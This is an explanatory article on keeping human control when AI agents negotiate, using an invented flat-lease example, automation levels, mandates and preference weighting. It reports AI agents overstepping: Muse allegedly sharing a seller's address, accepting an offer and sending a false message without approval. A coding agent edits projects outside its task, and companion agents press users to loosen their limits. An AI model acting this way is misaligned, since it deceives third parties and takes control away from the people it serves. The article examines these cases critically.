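# Keeping human control when AI agents negotiate with each other

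## What does it mean to stay in control while agents negotiate?

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. Computer scientists have worked on it since the early 1980s. For most of that time the software traded on exchanges, bid in online auctions or competed against other research programs. By 2026 companies were trying it on supplier contracts, and ordinary people were trying it on their subscriptions. The people whose money is at stake are usually doing something else while the software exchanges offers. Staying in control means they can shape what the software aims for and agrees to, and can stop it in time when it goes wrong.

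The principal is the person or organisation that an AI system negotiates for. The agent here is the AI system, though lawyers use the word for anyone with authority to act for somebody else. The counterpart is the person or agent on the other side of the negotiation.

### A lease as an example

In an invented example, Ana is looking for a flat, and her agent negotiates with a landlord's agent over the monthly rent, the length of the lease and the move-in date. Ana hopes to pay €1,200 a month and would pay at most €1,400. The landlord would accept no less than €1,150.

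A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. Ana's is €1,400 and the landlord's is €1,150. Ana hopes to pay €1,200, but she would still take the flat at a higher rent, up to €1,400. The bargaining range is the set of terms both sides would accept, which here is any rent from €1,150 to €1,400. If the landlord's minimum were €1,450, there would be no range, and the right result for Ana would be no lease.

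Any rent inside the range leaves both sides better off than no deal, but the rent determines how they split the gain. At €1,200 a month, Ana pays €200 less than her limit and the landlord gets €50 more than the floor. At €1,390, Ana pays only €10 less than her limit and the landlord gets €240 more than the floor. Over a one-year lease, the difference between the top and bottom of the range is €3,000. An agent that signs at €1,390 has obeyed Ana's limit but served her badly, so control requires more than a limit.

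Negotiating the length and the date as well as the rent is more complicated, but it lets the parties trade one issue for another. *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents* (Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais, 2009) gives the example of a sales director who needs 10,000 suits quickly and a logistics director who says the factory needs four months. They settle once the sales director accepts a smaller second order, which matters little to sales but a lot to logistics. Negotiation researchers call it logrolling when each party yields on what it cares about least. If Ana's landlord fears an empty flat more than a low rent, she might get a lower rent by accepting a longer lease. Her agent can make that trade safely only if it has learned how she feels about a longer lease, and finding out what people want (preference elicitation) is a separate problem.

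An offer proposes terms and can still lapse, while a commitment binds the principal or can't be withdrawn without some loss. Ana's agent makes an offer when it writes that €1,250 would suit her, and a commitment when it signs the lease or pays a deposit. The distinction isn't always clear, because a counterpart can often turn an offer into a deal by accepting it. Some messages bind nobody but still can't be reversed. Once the landlord's agent has read that Ana would go up to €1,400, no later message can undo the disclosure.

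### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually focus on where the person stands in relation to "the loop", the process by which a system reaches a decision and acts on it. A 1965 review for NASA already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a more precise version that Human Rights Watch wrote for weapons in 2012. A robot with a human in the loop can select a target and use force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A robot with a human out of the loop acts without any human input.

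In a negotiation, if Ana is in the loop, her agent waits for her at each step. If she is on the loop, the agent sends offers by itself, but she watches and can interrupt. If she is out of the loop, the agent negotiates and closes the deal without her.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) apply "human in the loop" to systems in which the AI runs the process and calls in a person only for exceptions. They prefer "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person makes the decision and the software only advises. A product advertised as having a human in the loop may therefore pause only for exceptions, not at every step.

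*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, introduced a finer scale with ten levels of automation. The middle column below paraphrases the version later writers usually give. The right-hand column applies each level to one counter-offer in Ana's lease, again with invented details.

| Level | What the computer does | Ana's counter-offer |
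|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Ana works out and sends the offer herself |
| 2 | Presents all the options | The agent lists every reply open to her |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shortlists three replies |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends €1,220 |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It sends €1,220 once she says yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends €1,220 in ten minutes unless she stops it |
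| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the offer and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It sends the offer; she can ask what it sent |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It sends the offer and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the offer whatever she says |

Roughly, levels 1 to 5 put Ana in the loop, level 6 puts her on the loop, and levels 8 to 10 leave her out of it. Level 7 can leave her with a lot of control or almost none, depending on whether the step is an offer or a commitment. If the agent reports an offer right after sending it, Ana can still stop the next one, so she is effectively on the loop. If it reports a signature right after signing, she finds out too late to stop it.

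DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would go further and abandon the idea of the loop altogether. His main objection is that whether a person is in the loop depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, if Ana's agent haggles alone for an hour and then shows her the lease to sign, she is out of the loop for each offer but in the loop for the lease as a whole. He also objects that the idea sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so an absent-minded yes counts as much as a careful one, and that it ignores whatever people did earlier to set the system up.

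These objections seem right for negotiation, but the words are still useful if one names the step they apply to. Sheridan later moved in this direction when he and two co-authors split automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. Ana might let her agent search listings at level 8 but insist on level 5 for the signature. Like a negotiation, military targeting has stages, and DiNapoli's own proposal for it is "meaningful human control", which people establish by various means and at different stages.

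### Four points of control

Lopes and colleagues report that most models of negotiation have three phases, in which the parties first prepare, then trade offers and look for a solution, and finally settle. A principal can exert control in each phase and again after the deal.

Before the talks, the principal has an intent and gives the agent a mandate. The intent is everything Ana wants from the negotiation, including limits and priorities she has never put into words. The mandate is the recorded statement of what her agent may negotiate and agree to. The two always differ somewhat. For example, a mandate that contains only the ceiling of €1,400 permits a lease of any length at €1,399.

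While agents negotiate, a principal stays in control through escalation, in which the agent pauses and refers a question or decision to the principal. A columnist describes an everyday example in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* Muse, the consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026, found him a cheaper plan from his own internet provider, then asked whether he wanted it to phone the provider's customer service line and ask for the retention team. Cheng and Cheng suggest triggers for such pauses, including a large financial impact, low model confidence, and a case unfamiliar to the system. Each pause takes some of the principal's attention, so an agent that asks about everything saves no work.

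At the moment of commitment, the principal can reserve the right to approve a particular step or deal before it takes effect. Ana reads the final terms and either accepts them or doesn't. People tend to picture this when they think of human control. Approval keeps a bad lease from binding her, but it does less to get her a good one. By the time she sees €1,390, the haggling is over, and her only alternative may be to start again with another flat.

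After an agent makes a deal, its user can still turn to revocation and redress. Revocation withdraws a mandate, or a standing permission such as access to a bank account, before it expires. Redress means having a bad deal undone or being compensated for it. Revocation doesn't undo deals already made, so Ana could cut off her agent the morning after it signs a lease and still owe the rent.

At the later of the four points, Ana has more information but less room to change the outcome. A mandate takes her only a few minutes, but she has to write it before she knows what the landlord's agent will propose. At the end she knows everything it proposed but can change little. Most workable arrangements will combine several of the points, since none can replace the others.

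### From bidding software to assistants that haggle

Each generation of negotiating software has put the person's control at a different one of these points. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, by Tim Baarslag, Michael Kaisers and colleagues, dates interest in the field to the work of Smith and Sycara in the 1980s. The most successful programs in practice were simple. High-frequency trading agents work on financial exchanges without human intervention, and "sniping" agents on eBay bid at the last possible second. They mostly follow rules set in advance, so people exercise nearly all their control before the first bid. Negotiation support systems leave the decisions to people throughout. Inspire, which was widely used, helps and trains people who negotiate for themselves.

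Academic work went beyond fixed rules but lost some predictability. In a 2009 survey, Lopes and colleagues divided the field into theoretical models and practical systems. The theoretical models drew on game theory and could guarantee, for instance, that no other deal would help one side without hurting the other, but most assumed rational agents that knew each other's payoff from every possible outcome. The practical systems found acceptable deals in realistic settings without such assumptions, but often with "no precise understanding of how and why they behave the way they do". This problem predates language models, and it matters for control because a principal who cannot predict an agent has trouble writing a mandate for it.

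*When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) asked why so few truly autonomous negotiators had reached the real world. It argued that autonomy has three dimensions. An agent is self-sufficient if it can take care of itself, and self-directed if it has the freedom and the means to pursue its goals. It is interdependent if it can work with others and "influence and be influenced by team members", in this case the user. The field had achieved all three, but "just not all at the same time". Trading bots were self-sufficient but tightly constrained. The agents that researchers entered in the annual automated negotiation competition were self-directed, but usually took the user's preferences as given. Support systems were interdependent, but left the decisions to people.

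In the paper's third dimension, interdependence, influence runs both ways between the agent and its user. An agent that talks its user into a worse deal therefore counts as interdependent, so the term means less than that the agent answers to its user. The core of the paper's argument has still held up. More freedom does not by itself make an agent a better representative, and its link to the user has to develop alongside that freedom.

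According to the same paper, agents needed further development before they could settle even a personalised renewal of an energy or mobile phone contract. That has begun to change. *AI agents can save you money* (2026), a report from the New England public broadcaster NEPM, describes how Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, used Muse to cancel one subscription by phone and negotiate another down, which saved him about $500 a year. Earlier, Muse had noticed a price drop on shirts he had bought and suggested what to write to the shop. He sent the message himself and got $54.11 back. The same person used the same product at about level 4 on the 1978 scale for the shirts and well above that level for the phone calls.

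It is hard to tell how many people have agents negotiate for them. Meta says that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, according to NEPM. But it names shopping as the most common use, and shopping may not involve any negotiation.

Claims about businesses' use of AI negotiators are stronger than the evidence for them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale on binding supplier contracts. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) more cautiously describes retailers as only beginning to let software make deals. It attributes the account of Walmart's negotiating agent to the website of Pactum, which sells it. Pactum says its bots have extended payment terms across thousands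 of Walmart's suppliers. That is plausible and would be a large deployment, but a seller's description of its own product is weak evidence for how much authority the bots have or how often a buyer at Walmart steps in.

In these reports, only one side of the negotiation uses an agent. Negotiations with agents on both sides have so far taken place mainly in experiments, some of them very large. PYMNTS describes MIT research that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. NEPM cites surveys in which shoppers are growing more comfortable with agents but still prefer to keep control of the final purchase.

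## Which decisions should stay with the human?

The final purchase, which some shoppers want to control, is the most obvious decision to reserve for the human, but it isn't always the most important. An agent can give away a home address or promise somebody else's help long before any money changes hands.

A principal can treat a decision in one of three ways. She can keep it and make the choice herself, with the agent supplying facts. She can have the agent ask, which means it prepares a specific proposal and waits for her approval. Or she can delegate it, and the agent acts within its mandate and reports afterwards.

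### What makes a decision the principal's own

The clearest reason to keep a decision with the human is that it can't be undone. If Ana can easily reverse a mistake, she can let her agent act and correct it later. Otherwise, she can only control the step before it happens. She can easily drop an enquiry about a flat, but if the agent gives notice on her current flat before anyone has signed the new lease, she may end up with neither flat.

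The stakes depend on the person as well as the sum. An extra €100 a month might annoy one tenant and force another to sell her car. The agent's developer can't know which tenant Ana is, so one spending threshold for all users will be wrong for many of them. She should set the figure because she bears the loss. (How likely a mistake has to be before a question is worth the interruption is a separate calculation.)

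Some decisions are about means, such as which viewing slot fits Ana's calendar, and a well-informed agent can make them. Others are about values. Whether a shorter commute is worth losing a balcony depends on how Ana wants to live, which an agent can't determine from market data, however capable it becomes. But Ana can turn a question of value into one of means by answering it once. If she says she would accept a second year for at least €50 off the monthly rent, her agent can make that trade without her.

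Private information needs its own test because a disclosure can't be undone and its harm may appear only later. A landlord who learns Ana's salary may later insist on a higher rent. The recipient matters as much as the information. Her bank already knows what she earns, and a landlord may have good reason to ask, but someone selling her a second-hand sofa has no good reason to.

Ana can accept a risk for herself but not for other people. Suppose the landlord wants a guarantor, and her agent proposes her brother, whose name and job it found in her email. He would have to pay if she didn't, so only he can agree to that.

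Decisions about obligations that nobody foresaw should also stay with the human. If the landlord offers Ana €80 off the rent for looking after his garden, the price is well within her limit, but she would be taking on a weekly job. Her mandate doesn't mention gardens only because the subject never occurred to her. Programmers have the same problem with coding agents. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent stayed inside the workspace but changed other projects too.

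Finally, the other limits work only if the agent can't change them. If it can raise Ana's €1,400 ceiling whenever the talks stall, the ceiling doesn't limit it. The limits can also fail if the agent passes the job to a second agent that Ana didn't choose. The second agent may not have her instructions, and she may not be able to switch it off.

A decision that meets one of these tests needn't stay entirely with Ana. If she can judge a finished proposal with a yes or no, the agent only needs to ask her. Asking works less well when she has to talk to somebody else first, or when the agent would be arguing for looser limits on itself. The table sorts eight decisions this way, using invented details.

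| Decision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offers up to €1,250, each subject to her signature | Delegate | She can still withdraw, and the price is well below her limit |
| A move-in date within the fortnight she named | Delegate | She has already said that any of these dates suits her |
| A second year for €60 off the monthly rent | Ask, unless she has already named her price | It trades her freedom to move for money |
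| Sending her payslips to the landlord's agent | Ask | It gives private information to a new recipient |
| Looking after the garden | Ask | She never considered such a duty |
| Signing the new lease, then giving notice on the old flat | Ask | Neither is easy to reverse, but a yes or no settles each |
| Naming her brother as guarantor | Keep | He carries the risk, so she has to talk to him |
| Going above €1,400, or bringing in another agent | Keep | It changes the agent's own authority |

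*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes a similar three-way split but sorts decisions by risk alone. The AI system makes routine, low-risk decisions itself, proposes moderate-risk decisions under human supervision, and only supports a human's decision when the risk is high. Sorting by risk is a reasonable start, but people tend to judge the risk of a sale by its price.

### A keyboard sale and a home address

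In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs one sale, of a Logitech keyboard listed for CA$15, from screenshots he posted. A buyer arranged to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 in the evening, reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb says Muse accepted a low offer and gave out his address without his approval, and that he found out only afterwards.

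The evidence is Robb's account and his screenshots. NDTV Profit points out that these don't show why the agent acted as it did or exactly how it shared the address. Robb may, for instance, have agreed to a setting that allowed it. Meta had said that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*. If Robb's account is right, that safeguard didn't cover his address or didn't work.

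A rule that requires approval only for large payments would have let this sale through, because a mistake over a CA$15 keyboard costs a few dollars. Under the disclosure test, Muse would have needed Robb's approval, because a stranger who has learned where someone lives can't unlearn it. How much that matters again depends on the person. Robb told his followers that he was lucky to live in a building with security, while the technology writer Ray Wong noted that the same mistake would be far worse for a woman living alone. The buyer also suffered, since he had driven 30 minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, and then received a false message.

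Banning Muse from ever sharing the address would have been too strict, because a buyer collecting a keyboard has to know where to go. Muse could have asked Robb once a specific buyer had agreed on a price and a time, and Robb could then have approved or suggested a café instead. Robb later told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. That rule would have stopped this sale, but it doesn't cover sharing the address, so an agent that followed it literally could still tell a casual enquirer where he lives.

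The disclosure test also applies to what a principal shows her own agent. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), Sataua quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, who warns that users can later withdraw an agent's access but there is "no taking back" data it has already seen.

### The case for keeping more

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people give AI systems more control. They reviewed agent products and research, and sorted systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, developers decide which functions exist, and the model chooses which to use, when and how. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the system writes and runs new code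 beyond predefined constraints.

They then considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. Greater autonomy can increase some benefits, including efficiency and help suited to the user. But it also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, partly because steps that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. They warned, for example, that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and preferred semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. In early 2025 they wrote that technology companies were holding back from agents that buy things autonomously. By September 2026 Meta was saying that Muse could make purchases and negotiate for its users.

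They don't propose to rule out fourth-level agents, such as one that negotiates Ana's lease with a fixed set of tools. They also didn't measure how often the harms or benefits occur. Their most useful point for negotiation is that developers can block an agent's messages to third parties while they control its functions, but an agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block. This is a strong reason to let only humans widen the agent's authority.

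A second argument concerns the quality of control. DiNapoli prefers the standard of "meaningful human control" to that of having a human in the loop. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of it and also argues that being in the loop is not enough, since the person's job may consist of pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

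Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail the first requirement, because they see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but can't do it. The two authors adapt these requirements into conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

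The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if they were different. Good results are not enough to meet it. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, suppose that Ana cares most about a short commute, and her agent finds her a flat next to her office, but only because it was the cheapest. If a slightly cheaper flat had come up an hour away, the agent would have taken that instead. The automatic reply in the keyboard sale failed the condition more plainly, since it went out without any check on whether Robb was at home.

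The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. One person has to understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition. Something similar could happen with a shopping agent if its engineers know how often it misreads a message, while the user feels responsible for the sale but believes the agent is more careful than it is. (Who has a legal duty to supervise is a different matter.)

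This account doesn't require a person to approve every step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, so a careful mandate may count as control. They leave open whose reasons a system should track. Ana's agent should presumably respond to her reasons and to housing law, but people can reasonably disagree about how much weight it should give the landlord's reasons.

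### The case for delegating more

One argument for wide delegation is that each question an agent asks its user slows the work down. In *The Impacts of the Relation between Users and Software Agents*, a doctoral thesis on delegated negotiation, Yu (2016) writes that negotiating agents save time and staff, work faster than people, don't get distracted, and can avoid the inconsistencies of human negotiators. But one practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that constant prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

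The economic version of the argument goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts efficiently by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. In practice it takes time and trouble, so many deals that would help both sides never happen. Suppose Ana would pay €60 to move in a week early, and this would cost the landlord €40. At a price of €50, each side gains €10, but neither will spend an evening writing emails for that. Two agents could settle it in seconds. But if Ana and the landlord must each study and approve the result, and that takes more than €10 worth of their time, the deal is lost again. The losses from requiring approval are easy to overlook because nobody notices deals that never happened.

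Delegation might also give people representation they can't otherwise afford. A company that lets hundreds of flats can pay a lawyer to draft its lease, while most tenants read it alone. An agent that spots an unusual clause and asks for its removal would reduce that disadvantage. The tenants with the least time or confidence have the most to gain, but they are the least able to supervise an agent closely, so they could lose most of the benefit under a strict rule of human approval. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list a more level playing field among the possible benefits of agents, although their example is a meeting assistant that displays how long each person has spoken.

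Even someone who favours wide delegation has a reason to leave users some control, because people who feel they have none may not delegate at all. An online experiment by Yu supported the idea that users judge a negotiating agent partly by how much control they feel they have over it.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides could accept most of Ana's table. Neither argument requires her to approve every counter-offer, and neither justifies her agent volunteering her brother as guarantor. The two sides disagree mainly about the middle rows, where the agent asks for her approval, because they disagree about how much that approval protects her. Asking protects her if she reads the proposal and notices the garden clause, but it only wastes her time if she is tired and says yes anyway.

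Evidence from outside negotiation suggests that asking people to approve each action has some advantage over rules written in advance, but is still an unreliable safeguard. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. Yet people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

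The two sides also differ over what an agent should do when its mandate doesn't cover a situation. A cautious reading lets it do only what the principal has mentioned, while a permissive one lets it do anything she hasn't ruled out and would probably accept. The cautious reading seems right for new kinds of duty, which should be rare enough that questions about them won't wear Ana out. The permissive reading suits small variations on terms she has already discussed. If Ana's attention is scarce, that is also a reason to reserve a few decisions firmly for her, because she will probably read three questions more carefully than thirty.

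### Where users draw the line

Two studies from autumn 2026 asked people who use agents where they set limits, though neither was about negotiation. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

The firmest limits concerned private information and the agent's own authority. Of those 107 people, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on a machine. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion completely, though 69.2% were less likely to allow it than other actions. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Of the same 107 people, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the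 task, a criterion close to the test for unforeseen obligations.

By contrast, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only permissions. That makes sense for program code, but it would be risky in a negotiation, because an agent that can read Ana's payslips can also reveal her salary.

People reported these limits themselves and may not always keep to them. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be over-represented.

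In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied AI companions, which are agents that can use tools and that people treat as friends or partners. They inspected the code of 12 open-source projects without running it, and interviewed ten users who had built or modified their own companions. All ten were women, and nine described their agents as romantic partners, so the interviews are a poor guide to users in general.

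Spending and disclosure mattered to these users too. One let her agent order takeaway food but required it to ask her to confirm at the end. Another rarely interfered with what her agent wrote, but asked it to delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. Feng and colleagues propose a principle they call protective visibility, under which users should be able to inspect and correct an agent's records about them, as well as any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or a message to a third party, without having to read everything the agent writes.

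Several of these limits came only after something had gone wrong, as Robb's did. One participant restricted her agent to read-only access after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Some participants were also less firm than the programmers about the agent's authority. One deleted much of the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape her agent's behaviour, at what she called its "strong suggestion". Another was reluctant to give her agent a camera, but might have considered one pointed away from her if the agent had asked strongly enough. Feng and colleagues don't consider either case harmful in itself, but they warn that companion designs could make such requests more persuasive. A negotiating agent might press Ana for a higher ceiling in the same way, which would pass the landlord's pressure on to her.

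## How does a person tell an agent what they want?

Even if only Ana can sign a lease, her agent needs her preferences to decide which leases to bring to her. Finding out what someone wants, called preference elicitation, takes more than collecting general wishes. Most people can say they'd like a cheap flat on a short lease, but an agent answering a counter-offer also needs to be told how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter lease.

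### From wishes to terms

Ana and her agent start by listing the issues, the separate terms the parties can negotiate. She thinks of the rent, the length of the lease and the move-in date. A lease also covers the deposit, repairs and future rent increases, and a first-time tenant may not realise she can negotiate those too. Baarslag and colleagues warn that ordinary users can't be expected to model a negotiation formally, and that a wrong model leads to bad deals even if the agent understands the user's tastes. They expected experts to do this work, such as estate agents who would supply their knowledge to other people's software. A language model can now suggest the usual terms of a lease, but Ana still has to say which ones matter to her.

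Next she sets her reservation values. Her €1,400 ceiling covers only the rent, so she also needs a minimum for the package as a whole. The best guide to that minimum is what she would do without a deal. If she could renew her current lease, the agent should reject any lease she likes less than that one.

She then ranks or weights the issues. A ranking puts them in order of importance, while weights also show how much more one matters than another. If Ana says only that rent comes first and lease length second, her agent can't determine whether to give up €20 or €120 a month for a shorter lease.

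Some terms aren't negotiable, and the agent has to treat them differently. Suppose Ana has a cat. If permission to keep pets is one more weighted issue, a low enough rent will outweigh it, and the agent will choose a lease that forbids the cat. The agent should instead discard every such lease before it compares the rest. But each absolute condition shrinks the set of possible deals. If Ana insists on a balcony that she would give up for €100 off the rent, she'll never hear about some flats she would have liked.

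Finally, she decides what the agent may tell the other side. Keeping everything secret would hurt her, because the landlord can't offer a shorter lease in return for more rent unless he learns that she wants one. She might let the agent reveal that preference but not how much she would pay for it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent advertised for a bike and carelessly mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for about $75, and they settled on $65. The disclosure may have done no harm, since every participant had the same $100 budget, but a landlord doesn't normally know a tenant's limit.

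Forbidding the agent to state a figure may not be enough. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can work out what a buyer would pay from how her agent acts on the description she gave it, even if it never discloses the amount. For example, an agent that has read that Ana is a surgeon who hates noise may ask questions that only a well-paid tenant would ask. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed, but Ana can easily leave out personal details that the agent doesn't need.

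### The lease in numbers

Negotiation researchers often turn the list of issues into a utility function, a formula that gives each possible deal a score. The simplest kind is additive:

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the value of the deal on one issue, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Each w is that issue's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ana's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for lease length and 0.2 for the move-in date (all invented). The value of the rent falls in a straight line from 1 at €1,200 to 0 at €1,400, so v = (1,400 − rent) / 200. A 12-month lease has a value of 1, and a 24-month lease has a value of 0. The landlord's agent makes two offers with the same move-in date, which suits Ana moderately well.

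| Offer | Rent value | Length value | Date value | Score with true weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Score with wrong weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: €1,300 for 12 months | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B: €1,220 for 24 months | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

With her true weights, offer A scores 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.65 and offer B scores 0.45 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.55, so she should take A. But if the agent has recorded weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.73. The agent then follows its instructions correctly and picks the wrong lease. Nothing in its records would look like a mistake, because B is well under her ceiling and has the higher score.

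The error is easier to see in euros. With the true weights, €200 of rent is worth 0.5, so a short lease, which Ana weights at 0.3, is worth €120 a month to her, more than the €80 she would save with B. With the wrong weights, a short lease is worth only about €29 a month, so B looks better. A smaller error could also change the result. If the weight of the date stays at 0.2, B overtakes A once the weight of rent exceeds about 0.57.

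An agent should check its weights with the user by translating them into questions about concrete trade-offs, because few people could say whether their weight for rent is 0.5 or 0.6. It could ask, for example, whether they'd pay €80 a month to be free after one year instead of two, which many people could answer. The agent can also look for contradictions. Ana's weights imply that she would need €120 off the rent to stay a second year. If she had once said that €50 would persuade her, the agent should ask which is right.

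An additive formula also assumes that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others, but in real leases it often does. If Ana can leave a two-year lease after the first year, its length hardly bothers her. A formula could include such dependencies, but Baarslag and colleagues point out that when the dependencies are complicated enough, even scoring a single proposal can become computationally intractable. They discuss a compromise in which the agent calculates with a detailed model and shows the user a simpler one. This makes the system easier to use, but it adds a risk for control, since Ana might approve the simple model while the agent acts on details she hasn't seen.

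### Five ways to find out

Agents built on language models usually learn a person's preferences through an interview. In Project Deal, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each agent. Interviews can pick up wishes that forms have no field for. For example, one participant wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler" because he was trading with colleagues.

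Ordinary language is much vaguer about amounts. If Ana says that rent matters most, that she'd rather not be tied down and that the date matters a bit, both sets of weights in the table fit her words, but her agent still has to choose between A and B. If the agent has no formula, the choice happens inside the model, and she has no weights to inspect.

The prices people gave in the Project Deal interviews seem to have mattered more than the tone they asked for. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Project Deal was a pilot in a friendly office market, so it doesn't show that tone never matters, but it suggests that a user with ten minutes to instruct an agent should spend most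 of them on prices.

A user can also fill in a formal utility function herself. This gives her more control because she can inspect and correct every number. But a form with boxes for weights makes the mistake in the table easy to make. Someone who types 0.7 for rent because it obviously matters most to her may not have considered what that weight implies for a second year.

Ranking offers is easier for Ana. If she says she prefers A of the two offers, the agent can infer that her weight for length is more than 0.4 times her weight for rent. That answer rules out the wrong weights, since 0.1 is less than 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. But with rents in steps of €10, two lengths and 14 move-in dates, there are already 588 possible leases. She won't rank more than a handful, so the agent has to choose the comparisons that best narrow down her weights.

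An agent that learns from a person's past choices doesn't have to ask them anything. This works best when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly, as with groceries or household electricity. Most people rent flats too rarely for that, and Ana's last lease may reflect what she could afford as a student rather than what she wants now. Even a good model of someone's tastes can miss what they need. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

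Baarslag and colleagues favour asking the user questions during the negotiation. The user answers fewer questions at the start, and the agent can wait until it knows which answers would make a difference. They suggest choosing questions by their expected value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with the answer than without it.

In the lease example, suppose the agent considers the two sets of weights equally likely. On average, A scores (0.65 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.60 and B scores (0.55 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.64, so without asking it would choose B. If it first asks Ana whether she'd pay €80 more for the shorter lease, it can choose A in one case and B in the other, for an average of (0.65 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.69. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.05. A question about the move-in date wouldn't raise the score at this point, because both offers have the same date, although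 it might have looked just as important on a questionnaire before the talks.

The calculation depends on the agent estimating its own uncertainty reasonably well. An agent that is wrongly certain of the weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 calculates that the question has no value and never asks it. Questions also tire people. Baarslag and colleagues call this elicitation fatigue and note that users are often unwilling or unable to engage with a negotiation system at length, particularly about privacy.

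Each method makes up for a weakness in another, so a sensible agent would combine them. It could use a short interview to establish the issues and the absolute conditions, test the weights with two or three comparisons, and save the remaining questions until real offers arrive.

### Why the instructions always have gaps

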